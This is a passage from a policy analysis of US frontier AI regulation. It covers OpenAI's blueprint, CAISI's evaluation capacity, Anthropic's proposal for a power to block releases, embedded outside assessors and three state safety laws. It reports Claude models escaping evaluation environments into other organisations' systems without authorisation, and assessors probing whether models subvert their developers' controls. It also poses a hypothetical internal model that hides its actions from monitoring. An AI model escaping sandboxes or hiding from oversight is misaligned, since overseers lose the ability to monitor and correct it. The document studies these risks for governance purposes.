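Lehane was clearer with reporters that morning, saying OpenAI would push for mandatory evaluation. "We don't think any specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally," he added. The blueprint only partly follows that principle, because it would require testing but still let each lab decide alone whether to release a model.

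### When the evaluators run out of time

The deadline rule could let models go untested when CAISI has more than it can evaluate in time. For example, if five labs each released four models a year that needed an evaluation, CAISI would have 20 to evaluate. With two teams, each taking six weeks per evaluation, it would complete about 17. The developers of the other three could legally release them untested after the deadline, even though nobody had judged those models the safest to skip.

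This would be worse if labs submitted models at the same time. Suppose all five labs submit a model in the same week and the deadline is eight weeks. The two teams finish two evaluations in week six and can't finish the next two until week 12, so three of the five models can be released in week eight without a completed evaluation.

Khan suggests a time-limited extension as an alternative to automatic release. If CAISI had six extra weeks in the same example, developers would wait until week 14 at the latest. The third and fourth evaluations would finish in week 12, so those two developers would wait four weeks longer than under OpenAI's rule. Only the fifth model could still be released without a completed evaluation. Its developer would wait six weeks longer than under OpenAI's rule, but the evaluation would have barely started by then and would not end until week 18.

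An extension helps with a rush but not with a permanent shortage. In the annual example, about three evaluations would carry over into the next year alongside 20 new ones, and the queue would grow until the extensions ran out too. A third team would solve the problem by raising capacity to 26 evaluations a year. A team of ten, another invented figure, would cost about $3.5 million a year at IFP's estimate of roughly $350,000 per technical employee. Computing would be extra, but Khan considers running the tests comparatively cheap. She sees experts, whom industry can pay more, and classified computing as the harder costs.

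CAISI's record suggests that the hypothetical workload is plausible. The office made its first agreements with labs in 2024 and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. It finished assessing the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after the model's release, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). At that pace, two teams could handle about 33 models a year. But GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, and under the blueprint CAISI would also have to judge how well a developer's safeguards worked in the deployed product. The office has also lost staff since then.

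The choice of default also affects whether developers want CAISI to work quickly. With automatic release, a lab that expects a bad report benefits when CAISI is slow. With an extension, CAISI's delays hold up the same lab's release, so the lab has a reason to support a larger budget for CAISI and to give evaluators good access early. Automatic release would also give an administration that disliked the mandate a way to weaken it without a vote in Congress. It could leave CAISI short of staff, and more models would be released untested.

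### Whether the mandate is only advisory

Khan mainly objects that the blueprint's "mandatory" evaluation is closer to advice. An evaluator that can't withhold permission works, in her words, as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". (A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.) A developer that ignored a warning would have to disclose it, which could damage the developer's reputation, and might be liable if severe harm followed. Khan thinks this is workable for most of the framework but weakest for catastrophes, because a lawsuit can't undo a biological attack.

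She adds that the requirement constrains labs least when CAISI is busiest, and the arithmetic above supports this. "Advisory" is less fair to the rest of the design, because OpenAI would require both testing and publication of the government's findings. At present a lab can decline testing and has no federal duty to publish those findings. A published warning that the developer ignored would also be strong evidence in any later lawsuit.

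The strength of the testing requirement would depend on liability rules that OpenAI has barely sketched. Khan points out that Congress would have to choose the standard of care, decide who could sue, and settle whether complying with the framework would protect a developer from liability or only count in its favour.

It is also unclear, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes, what should happen if an evaluation suggests that a model is too dangerous to deploy. OpenAI wants enforceable consequences for companies that fail to meet their safety obligations, including the obligation to put appropriate safeguards in place. A regulator could argue that a developer who released a model after such an evaluation had failed to safeguard it, and could seek a penalty. That would come close to the veto OpenAI says it doesn't want, though it would come after the release. Congress would need to make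 clear whether it intended this.

Khan considers it legitimate to keep a single government censor from blocking a company's release, but she thinks OpenAI's version removes the only binding way to stop a release.

Lehane replied in June that it was too early to discuss approvals until a robust evaluation process existed, telling reporters that "you have to do these first steps". He has a point, because a veto based on unreliable tests would be arbitrary, and nobody has an accepted test for loss of control or recursive self-improvement. That is a reason to postpone a power to block, but OpenAI's blueprint excludes one without setting a date to reconsider. It includes only a general line that CAISI should be able to take on new responsibilities as risks become clearer. Congress could instead phase in a power to block, starting with the risks that evaluators know how to measure.

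By July, Lehane described a more ambitious purpose for federal testing. He wrote that CAISI could shift frontier safety towards preventing harm, rather than relying mainly on accountability afterwards (Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). Under the blueprint, however, CAISI could prevent harm from a release only if the developer agreed to follow its advice.

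Mowshowitz expects that an alarming result would move the government and the labs to act anyway, which is another reply to Khan. Something similar happened ten days after Trump signed the order. On June 12, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had issued an export control directive suspending all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, inside or outside the United States (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*). Martin (2026) reported the next day in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* that Anthropic had cut access to both models. Section 3(c) did not prevent the directive because the department relied on export controls rather than the order.

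OpenAI gave way too. In July, after the White House request that Semafor had reported, Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials before the general release, without giving details, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*

These events support Mowshowitz's prediction, but they are an awkward defence of the blueprint. If the government will step in anyway, the developer doesn't in practice have the final decision that OpenAI promises, and it has no published standard to meet. Chatham House called the pattern a shift towards "ad hoc government control". By mid-July, Lehane was asking for "a consistent and repeatable approach".

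The reply also depends on CAISI having a finding to warn about, and if CAISI misses its deadline, it may not have one until the model is already in public use. A finding of a serious but debatable risk also might not be enough to make a White House act against a large American company.

### Anthropic's proposal for a power to block

Anthropic published a different proposal on June 10. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wants rules modelled on those of agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*). The release of a model that didn't meet high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed". He welcomed the June order as an incremental step and wrote that Anthropic's proposal went further. At the time, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described Anthropic's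 ideas as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

The company's detailed plan, *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (2026), is more cautious than the essay. It would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for risks from biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other risks worse. They would also have to engage an independent evaluator to examine the models and publish a review of the developer's risk report.

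Anthropic offers several options for what the government could do next. In the main one, an agency reviews the published documents and may act if it finds any of these violations:

- The developer hasn't completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator wasn't sufficiently qualified or disinterested.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
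- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards working.

The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could also seek limits on models already in use.

If overloaded evaluators miss the deadline, OpenAI would let the developer release the model without penalty. Under Anthropic's plan, a missing or rushed evaluation is itself a reason to act against the developer. That is safer for the public but could be harsh on developers. A mature supply of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet, as Anthropic recognises, so a developer could face a ban because it couldn't find anyone qualified to hire.

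The power to block is also narrower than the aviation comparison suggests. An aircraft maker needs a certificate before its planes can carry passengers, but the framework does not require the agency to approve each model before release. The agency would review what developers and evaluators publish, and could then stop the next model or restrict a current one.

Anthropic also lists safeguards against misuse of the power. One would let the agency act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of a model's risk. Another would require it to go to court for every remedy. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could impose a temporary measure, which would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period.

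A lot would then depend on the evaluator, which the developer hires. Anthropic worries that companies would look for a lenient one. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. OpenAI's pre-release evaluation has the advantage here because the evaluator would be CAISI, which developers would not choose or hire.

Congress could combine the two designs by requiring the CAISI evaluation that OpenAI proposes and letting the government ask a judge for a short halt when the findings show a significant risk of catastrophe. Otherwise, the developer would decide whether to release. This would go against the blueprint's rule that CAISI should not block deployments, but a developer facing a halt would at least know the grounds for it and could dispute them in court.

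## Checks on developers between model releases

A developer may use a new model inside the company for months before releasing it, and a test just before release reveals little about that period. OpenAI's blueprint therefore proposes duties that would apply all year, such as publishing safety reports and protecting whistleblowers. The most capable developers would also have to let in outside assessors, mainly to track recursive self-improvement (RSI).

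The June order places none of these duties on developers. Its closest provision is a clearinghouse for software flaws, which companies may choose to join. On September 29, the White House moved closer to OpenAI's position when Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord on frontier models. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

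### Safety reports and annual audits

The duty to publish is the closest to being ready for legislation. Khan thinks Congress could start from the frameworks and reports big labs already publish, along with the disclosure rules in California's law and the European Union's code of practice. Under the blueprint, a company would explain how it evaluates severe risks, what safeguards it uses, how it decides to release a model and how it tracks RSI. Congress would still have to decide how much detail to require, how often companies report and where they file.

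The developer would choose the redactions, as it would when disclosing CAISI's findings. Anthropic tried one remedy in 2025 by giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, both the full and redacted versions of a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. It asked METR to publish an opinion on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found them justified on balance. Anthropic also added some information about the withheld material at METR's suggestion. The arrangement worked because Anthropic volunteered for it and had redacted relatively little. A law would need a reviewer that the developer couldn't refuse and that had the power to settle disputes.

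Audits are further from being ready. Each large developer would hire an independent firm every year to check whether it was following the federal requirements and its own safety framework. Because the developer would pay the auditor, the auditor would have a reason to be lenient. Khan suggests the usual fixes of rotating auditors and having someone else select them. But she points out that hardly any firms are qualified to audit frontier AI, and that the common standards OpenAI wants them to use don't exist yet. Congress could pass the audit requirement now and delay its start until those standards exist.

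Even a strict auditor might miss the main problem, because a developer whose framework requires only weak safeguards will still pass an audit against that framework. Khan notes that the auditor also wouldn't check whether a public report was complete or its redactions fair.

### Reporting incidents

Under OpenAI's blueprint, developers would have to report "critical safety incidents", which include dangerous model behaviour and unauthorised access to sensitive weights. The draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan also contains a reporting duty, and Khan sees more agreement across the proposals on reporting than on anything else. However, OpenAI doesn't define "critical".

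Defining which incidents must be reported can take years. In 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act to make operators of essential services report serious cyberattacks. Four years later, Khan writes, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. In late September 2026, an Infosecurity Magazine headline described the operators as still bracing for the new rules. Congress could save time on AI by defining a reportable incident in the statute, perhaps by adapting California's law, instead of leaving the definition to an agency. It would also have to set a reporting deadline, say who receives the reports and decide what stays confidential.

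OpenAI's wording also leaves a gap, because the duty covers incidents "involving deployed models" and some of the most serious incidents companies disclosed in 2026 happened during testing. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Mascellino reports that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. If "deployed" means released to customers, a developer might not have to report similar incidents involving an unreleased model. A bill could avoid this by covering every model a developer is testing or using.

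Khan concludes that the duty would in effect exempt open-weight models, because a developer can't see what goes wrong once other people run its model on their own machines.

### Weights, whistleblowers and liability

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. OpenAI would require "cybersecurity and insider-threat protections" for unreleased weights, but it doesn't specify how strong they must be. If Congress enacted that wording, almost any company with a security team could claim to comply. The requirement would be more meaningful if the law named the kinds of attackers the protections had to withstand, since keeping out a foreign intelligence service costs far more than keeping out ordinary criminals.

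Whistleblower protection is one of the easiest duties to legislate. Khan points to the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank acts, which protect employees who report corporate and financial wrongdoing, and to California's AI law. The weakness is again a missing definition, because OpenAI would protect reports of "severe risks" without saying what makes a risk severe. If a company fired an engineer who had told a regulator that a manager switched off the monitoring of an internal model, it could argue in court that the lapse was too minor for the law to cover. OpenAI also refers only to employees, so Congress would have to add contractors and outside assessors to a bill if it wanted to protect them.

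Liability is the least developed part. OpenAI wants companies to remain accountable for severe harms and opposes "blanket safe harbors", or rules that would fully shield developers from lawsuits. The word "blanket" leaves room for narrower shields. Khan also objects that OpenAI ties liability to the size of the harm, whereas most liability law depends on whether the defendant was negligent or reckless. Under the framework, a careless developer that caused significant but not severe harm might face no claim. Khan considers liability essential to enforcing the other provisions, because audits and reports only reveal failures and do not impose consequences for them.

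### Why OpenAI puts self-improvement first

OpenAI calls recursive self-improvement (RSI) potentially "the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade" because it makes AI development harder for people to understand and steer. If models do more of the research, each generation arrives sooner, and companies and governments have less time to study it before the next replaces it. OpenAI also expects RSI to increase competition between developers and between countries, so any of them would lose more by slowing down. Testing before release could miss these problems because the models doing the research may not be available to the public.

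Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would work with developers, academics, security agencies and foreign partners to develop ways to measure RSI. Developers would then share "appropriate RSI-related measurements" with CAISI. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check those measurements using CAISI's methods. They would also review powerful models in internal use, how well each developer monitors them, and the security of its systems. The assessors would report to CAISI, which would advise policymakers on whether safeguards were keeping up.

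OpenAI doesn't say how often the checks would take place or who would decide which measurements are "appropriate". It doesn't require anyone to publish the assessors' findings, though it does for CAISI's pre-release evaluations. It also doesn't specify any response to a finding of very rapid self-improvement.

Khan sees the emphasis on RSI partly as framing that moves AI policy from consumer protection to national security, where the state takes the main role and the leading companies are more partners than regulated parties. In June she noted that RSI had no accepted measurement. Researchers have made progress since then, but not enough for a statute to rely on a single number.

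### What researchers can measure so far

The most detailed public attempt at a check between model releases is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October. They examined training compute, staffing, AI use, and benchmark results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

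METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

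This shows that progress sped up but doesn't explain why. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, that means Anthropic was progressing at twice the old rate with AI's help and would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without it. METR thought other factors had probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025.

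Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, and different ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to messier work. If Congress required extra safeguards once progress reached 1.5 times its earlier rate, Anthropic would meet that threshold on its own index but not when other developers' models are included.

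Khan warns that "whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous." Under the blueprint, CAISI would formally write the benchmarks, but the companies would help design the methods and supply the data. Khan accepts that CAISI needs their expertise, and recommends published methods, independent validation and final control by CAISI. If the benchmarks determined legal duties, CAISI would also have to invite public comment and give reasons when it changed them. That would limit the companies' quiet influence but slow revisions in a field that changes every few months.

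Anthropic's own reporting shows why an outside check is useful. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just under two and calling a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

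The public still can't examine most of the basis for these conclusions. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is serious because details of how a lab speeds up its research could help rivals do the same. It may also make RSI evidence the hardest kind to publish, so regulators would need to see it unredacted.

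Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a stronger conclusion from METR's figures, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But its study gives one estimate for one company, and only repeated measurements would show whether the speed-up is growing. The periodic assessments OpenAI proposes would provide them.

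### What the labs had granted outsiders by November

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* set a small-scale precedent for such assessments. Participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR could disclose only the private information they approved. It designed the exercise to be repeated on a schedule, whether or not a company was about to release a model.

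Anthropic went further in October, when it announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The team's six members use company equipment, office space and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Unlike bank examiners, METR has no legal powers and is there by invitation.

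OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors have different tasks:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, as described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a second METR assessment would test OpenAI's monitoring.
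- Transluce has six weeks from early December to review how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms of Transluce's pilot with OpenAI are the clearest guide to what OpenAI will accept. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. It can give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can report which requests OpenAI refused. It takes no payment beyond computing costs and equipment.

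Transluce says the pilot does not provide the "employee-level" access that Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to. He also quotes Apollo's interview terms, which bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

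The pilots cover internal models and monitoring, two of the blueprint's priorities for outside assessors. But none of the four has been publicly assigned to measure recursive self-improvement (RSI), which the blueprint treats as urgent. The company recently released data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. Those data track capability but don't show how much of any improvement came from AI doing the research.

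### Government assessors or certified firms

Khan questions whether the country needs a market of certified assessors. The federal government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many products for officials to examine themselves, but there are only about five frontier labs. She thinks government staff could start sooner, would not depend on the labs for payment, and could work more closely with classified information. If the number of models and internal uses grew too large, the government could also bring in private firms.

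METR's study suggests that the cost would be manageable. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks. Repeating it once a year at five labs would occupy about three full-time employees. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, this would cost around $1 million a year, a tenth of CAISI's current budget. Computing, secure facilities and the checks on security and monitoring would add to the cost. But certification would also cost CAISI money, because it would have to write the standards and vet the firms.

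The best argument for private assessors is that some already exist and are less exposed to political pressure than CAISI, which reportedly had to stop publishing its findings. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, partly to track RSI. OpenAI also wants "multiple sources of expertise rather than a single institutional gatekeeper", which would make it harder for one mistaken or compliant evaluator to mislead everyone.

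Private assessors also bring security risks. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed METR's public systems in the other. METR believes no sensitive information was taken. An assessor that held secrets from five labs would be a more attractive target than METR is today.

Khan's route looks better for RSI, at least at first, because the work is small enough for a government team and most of the underlying evidence is too sensitive to publish. CAISI could hire groups such as METR to help, so that the labs wouldn't choose or pay them. The law would have to give assessors a right of access, whoever employed them, because both companies currently decide whom to let in and for how long. The law should also require at least a public summary, so that an administration couldn't suppress an unwelcome result.

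### Federal purchasing

OpenAI proposes banning federal use of frontier systems that lack a recognised safety evaluation, which would put pressure on developers without regulating them. In sensitive settings, agencies would also have to stop buying products that rely on such systems, so a contractor couldn't avoid the rule by building an unevaluated model into its software.

Khan considers this one of the more enforceable proposals, because the government controls its own purchasing and needs no new authority. The president could therefore adopt it without waiting for Congress. However, the recognised evaluation does not yet exist. If only the labs with CAISI agreements could get one quickly, the rule would steer agencies towards a few established companies.

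As written, the rule also requires an evaluation but not a good result, so an agency could use a system that did badly. To prevent that, a directive would have to set a minimum standard, or at least require the agency to read the findings and explain its choice.

### Permission for competitors to share

OpenAI also asks for "legal certainty" so that developers can share threat intelligence, evaluation methods, lessons from incidents and best practices. The blueprint doesn't mention antitrust law, but Khan reads this as a request for an antitrust safe harbour, a guarantee that the government won't treat cooperation on safety as collusion.

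The request has a practical basis, because a lab that discovers criminals have found a way around its safeguards needs to warn the others quickly, and worries about antitrust could delay the warning. Congress could act soon on this part, since companies already have legal protection for sharing technical signs of a cyberattack. But Khan points out that this precedent covers narrow, factual information. Evaluation methods and best practices are closer to how the companies compete, and companies could use the same meetings to agree on when to release models or how capable to make them. Such an agreement might make the public safer, but it could also protect the largest labs from competition.

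The question became more pressing after the September accord, whose signatories agreed to meet regularly on safety standards, because a voluntary accord doesn't change antitrust law. Khan wants the antitrust agencies to weigh the effect on competition directly and to draw the permitted sharing narrowly. A bill could protect warnings about attacks and dangerous model behaviour straight away, but require the agencies' approval for any agreement on release dates or capability limits.

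## What would happen to state AI laws

The White House and OpenAI both want Congress to override state laws on frontier AI, but they disagree about what should replace those laws and when. The White House wants a light national standard with no new regulator. OpenAI wants Congress to first write the main duties in three state laws into federal law, then stop states from regulating the same risks. Congress has enacted neither plan, so state laws still apply to developers. California's law is already in force, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027.

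### What the White House has asked for

The June order doesn't deal with state law, so the administration's position comes from two earlier documents. Trump signed the first, Executive Order 14365 ("the December order"), on December 11, 2025. In its text, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he complains that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some states regulate beyond their own borders. Until a national standard exists, he wants federal agencies to put pressure on the states in several ways:

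- The Attorney General had 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States on that list would lose some of their remaining federal broadband money, and agencies would consider similar conditions for other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws.
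- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

The Attorney General set up the task force on January 9 with a memo to staff, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The task force doesn't itself change any company's duties. A state law stays in force until the department sues and a court grants an injunction, according to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*.

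In April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* said this appeared to be the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the December order. A ruling on Colorado's discrimination law wouldn't settle whether the department could defeat a law about catastrophic risk. But the order also told the Commerce Secretary to look for state laws that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose or report information. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois all rely on disclosure and reporting, so they are plausible targets.

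The second document, the White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) ("the March framework"), contains the administration's requests to Congress. It asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and not to create any new federal rulemaking body for AI. Existing regulators and industry-led standards would do the work instead. States would keep three kinds of power:

- general laws that also apply to AI companies and users, including laws against fraud and laws that protect children and consumers
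- zoning, including decisions about where data centres go
- rules on the state's own use of AI, for example in policing and schools

Under the March framework, states could not regulate AI development, unduly burden people who use AI for something otherwise lawful, or penalise developers for other people's crimes. The ban on regulating development matters most for the three state laws, because they apply specifically to companies that train very large models and cover what those companies do with the models internally. Congress probably could not enact that ban and leave the three laws intact, although the framework doesn't name them.

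The White House offers little on frontier risk to replace state AI laws. It wants national security agencies to have enough technical capacity to understand the most capable models and plan for their dangers, partly by consulting developers, but it would place no new duties on developers.

### The three state laws

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. She complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She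 signed the revised version on March 27, 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments*).

Illinois's SB 315 was still a bill when OpenAI cited it in the blueprint. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation," he said, according to the Daily Herald.

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Their shared definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. To count, the incident must involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or evading its developer's or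 user's control.

The table draws on the texts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It also uses the comparison in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
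|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers, from 2028 |
| Report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers, from 2028 |
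| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | In force from January 1, 2027, in stages |

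The laws also require large developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries give state officials some information about models before their release, but cover only what the developer has chosen to assess.

Illinois's audit is the most demanding provision. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and checks compliance with the whole section on safety frameworks, including its limits on redaction. That would partly answer Khan's objection that an auditor wouldn't check whether a company's redactions were fair. Illinois and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers, with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine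 credits Illinois with going beyond California on this point.

New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the requirement disappeared during months of negotiation that industry heavily influenced.

### What OpenAI means by reverse federalism

Under OpenAI's "reverse federalism", states work out common rules and Congress then adopts them for the whole country. OpenAI writes that the three state laws show a "meaningful consensus" about the core of frontier safety. The laws do agree on safety frameworks, reports on new models and incident reporting, but they agree less on the blueprint's other duties. Only Illinois requires audits, New York has no whistleblower protection, and none of the three laws lists recursive self-improvement among its catastrophic risks. OpenAI is therefore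 asking Congress for more than the three laws have in common.

OpenAI calls the state laws the foundation of federal legislation, "not its endpoint". Congress would then add what states can't easily provide, above all a formal role for CAISI. Once the federal framework is in place, Congress would preempt state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks".

OpenAI's preemption would be narrower than the White House's. It wouldn't preempt Colorado's discrimination law, for example, because discrimination isn't a frontier safety risk as the blueprint defines it. The White House could treat the same law as an undue burden. OpenAI would leave states free to act on issues such as youth protection, electricity and the environment, and AI education. The two sides agree most clearly about children, since the White House would also let states enforce general laws that protect them.

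The December order directs agencies to challenge state laws while there is still no national standard, whereas OpenAI would keep those laws until a federal framework exists.

### One incident under both plans

Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, a developer finds that a model it uses only internally has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring. The model did this during ordinary work, not in a test designed to provoke it. The behavior materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, but nobody has been hurt.

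Deception of this sort is one of the four kinds of critical safety incident listed in SB 53. The developer must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services by March 16, and to New York and Illinois, which allow 72 hours, by Thursday, March 4. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for failing to report. Smaller developers of frontier models have the same duty in California, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and California will publish only an anonymised annual summary.

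If Congress enacted the March framework, these duties would probably disappear, because they regulate how a company develops AI. The framework doesn't propose a federal reporting duty to replace them, though the developer could still report voluntarily to a national security agency. An FCC standard might replace the state duties, but the December order only directs the FCC's chairman to begin considering one.

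Under the blueprint, Congress would create a federal reporting duty before removing the state ones, so the developer could file one report instead of three. But OpenAI's version covers only deployed models, and California defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. If Congress adopted both that limit and California's definition, the federal duty would not cover this internal model. The state duties would also lapse, because they address the same risk of losing control. The developer would then not have to report to anyone, as under the White House plan.

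Another part of OpenAI's wording is stricter than California's, and Congress should keep it. SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. OpenAI would have developers report unauthorised access to sensitive weights even if it has caused no harm.

### The danger of a gap

Khan thinks the order of events is the most acute risk in OpenAI's plan. Congress could preempt state laws with one clause, while the evaluation methods, standards and assessors that the blueprint depends on could take years to put in place. If Congress passed the whole package at once, SB 53 could stop applying long before the federal system worked.

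The blueprint's wording doesn't rule out a gap between state and federal rules, because a framework could be "in place" when Congress passes it or when agencies can run it. Suppose Congress preempts state law in July 2027 and gives an agency two years to write the reporting rules. Reporting duties in all three states would end immediately, and Illinois's first audits would never take place. Developers would have no incident-reporting duty until July 2029, or later if the agency missed its deadline. Delay is a real possibility, since the rules for reporting cyberattacks on essential services have taken more than four years.

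Khan also points towards a solution, which is for Congress to copy the definitions and penalties in SB 53 wherever the state and federal requirements overlap. Publishing frameworks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers don't depend on CAISI, so those federal duties could begin on the day the state ones ended. Only the measures of recursive self-improvement and loss of control would have to wait for CAISI.

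A bill could therefore end each state duty only when its federal counterpart takes effect. California's reporting rule might end in 2027, and Illinois's audit rule only once federal audits had begun. Developers would have to comply with both systems for a while, which would give them a reason to help finish the federal one. They would lose that reason if preemption came first.

### Which laws regulate "the same" risks

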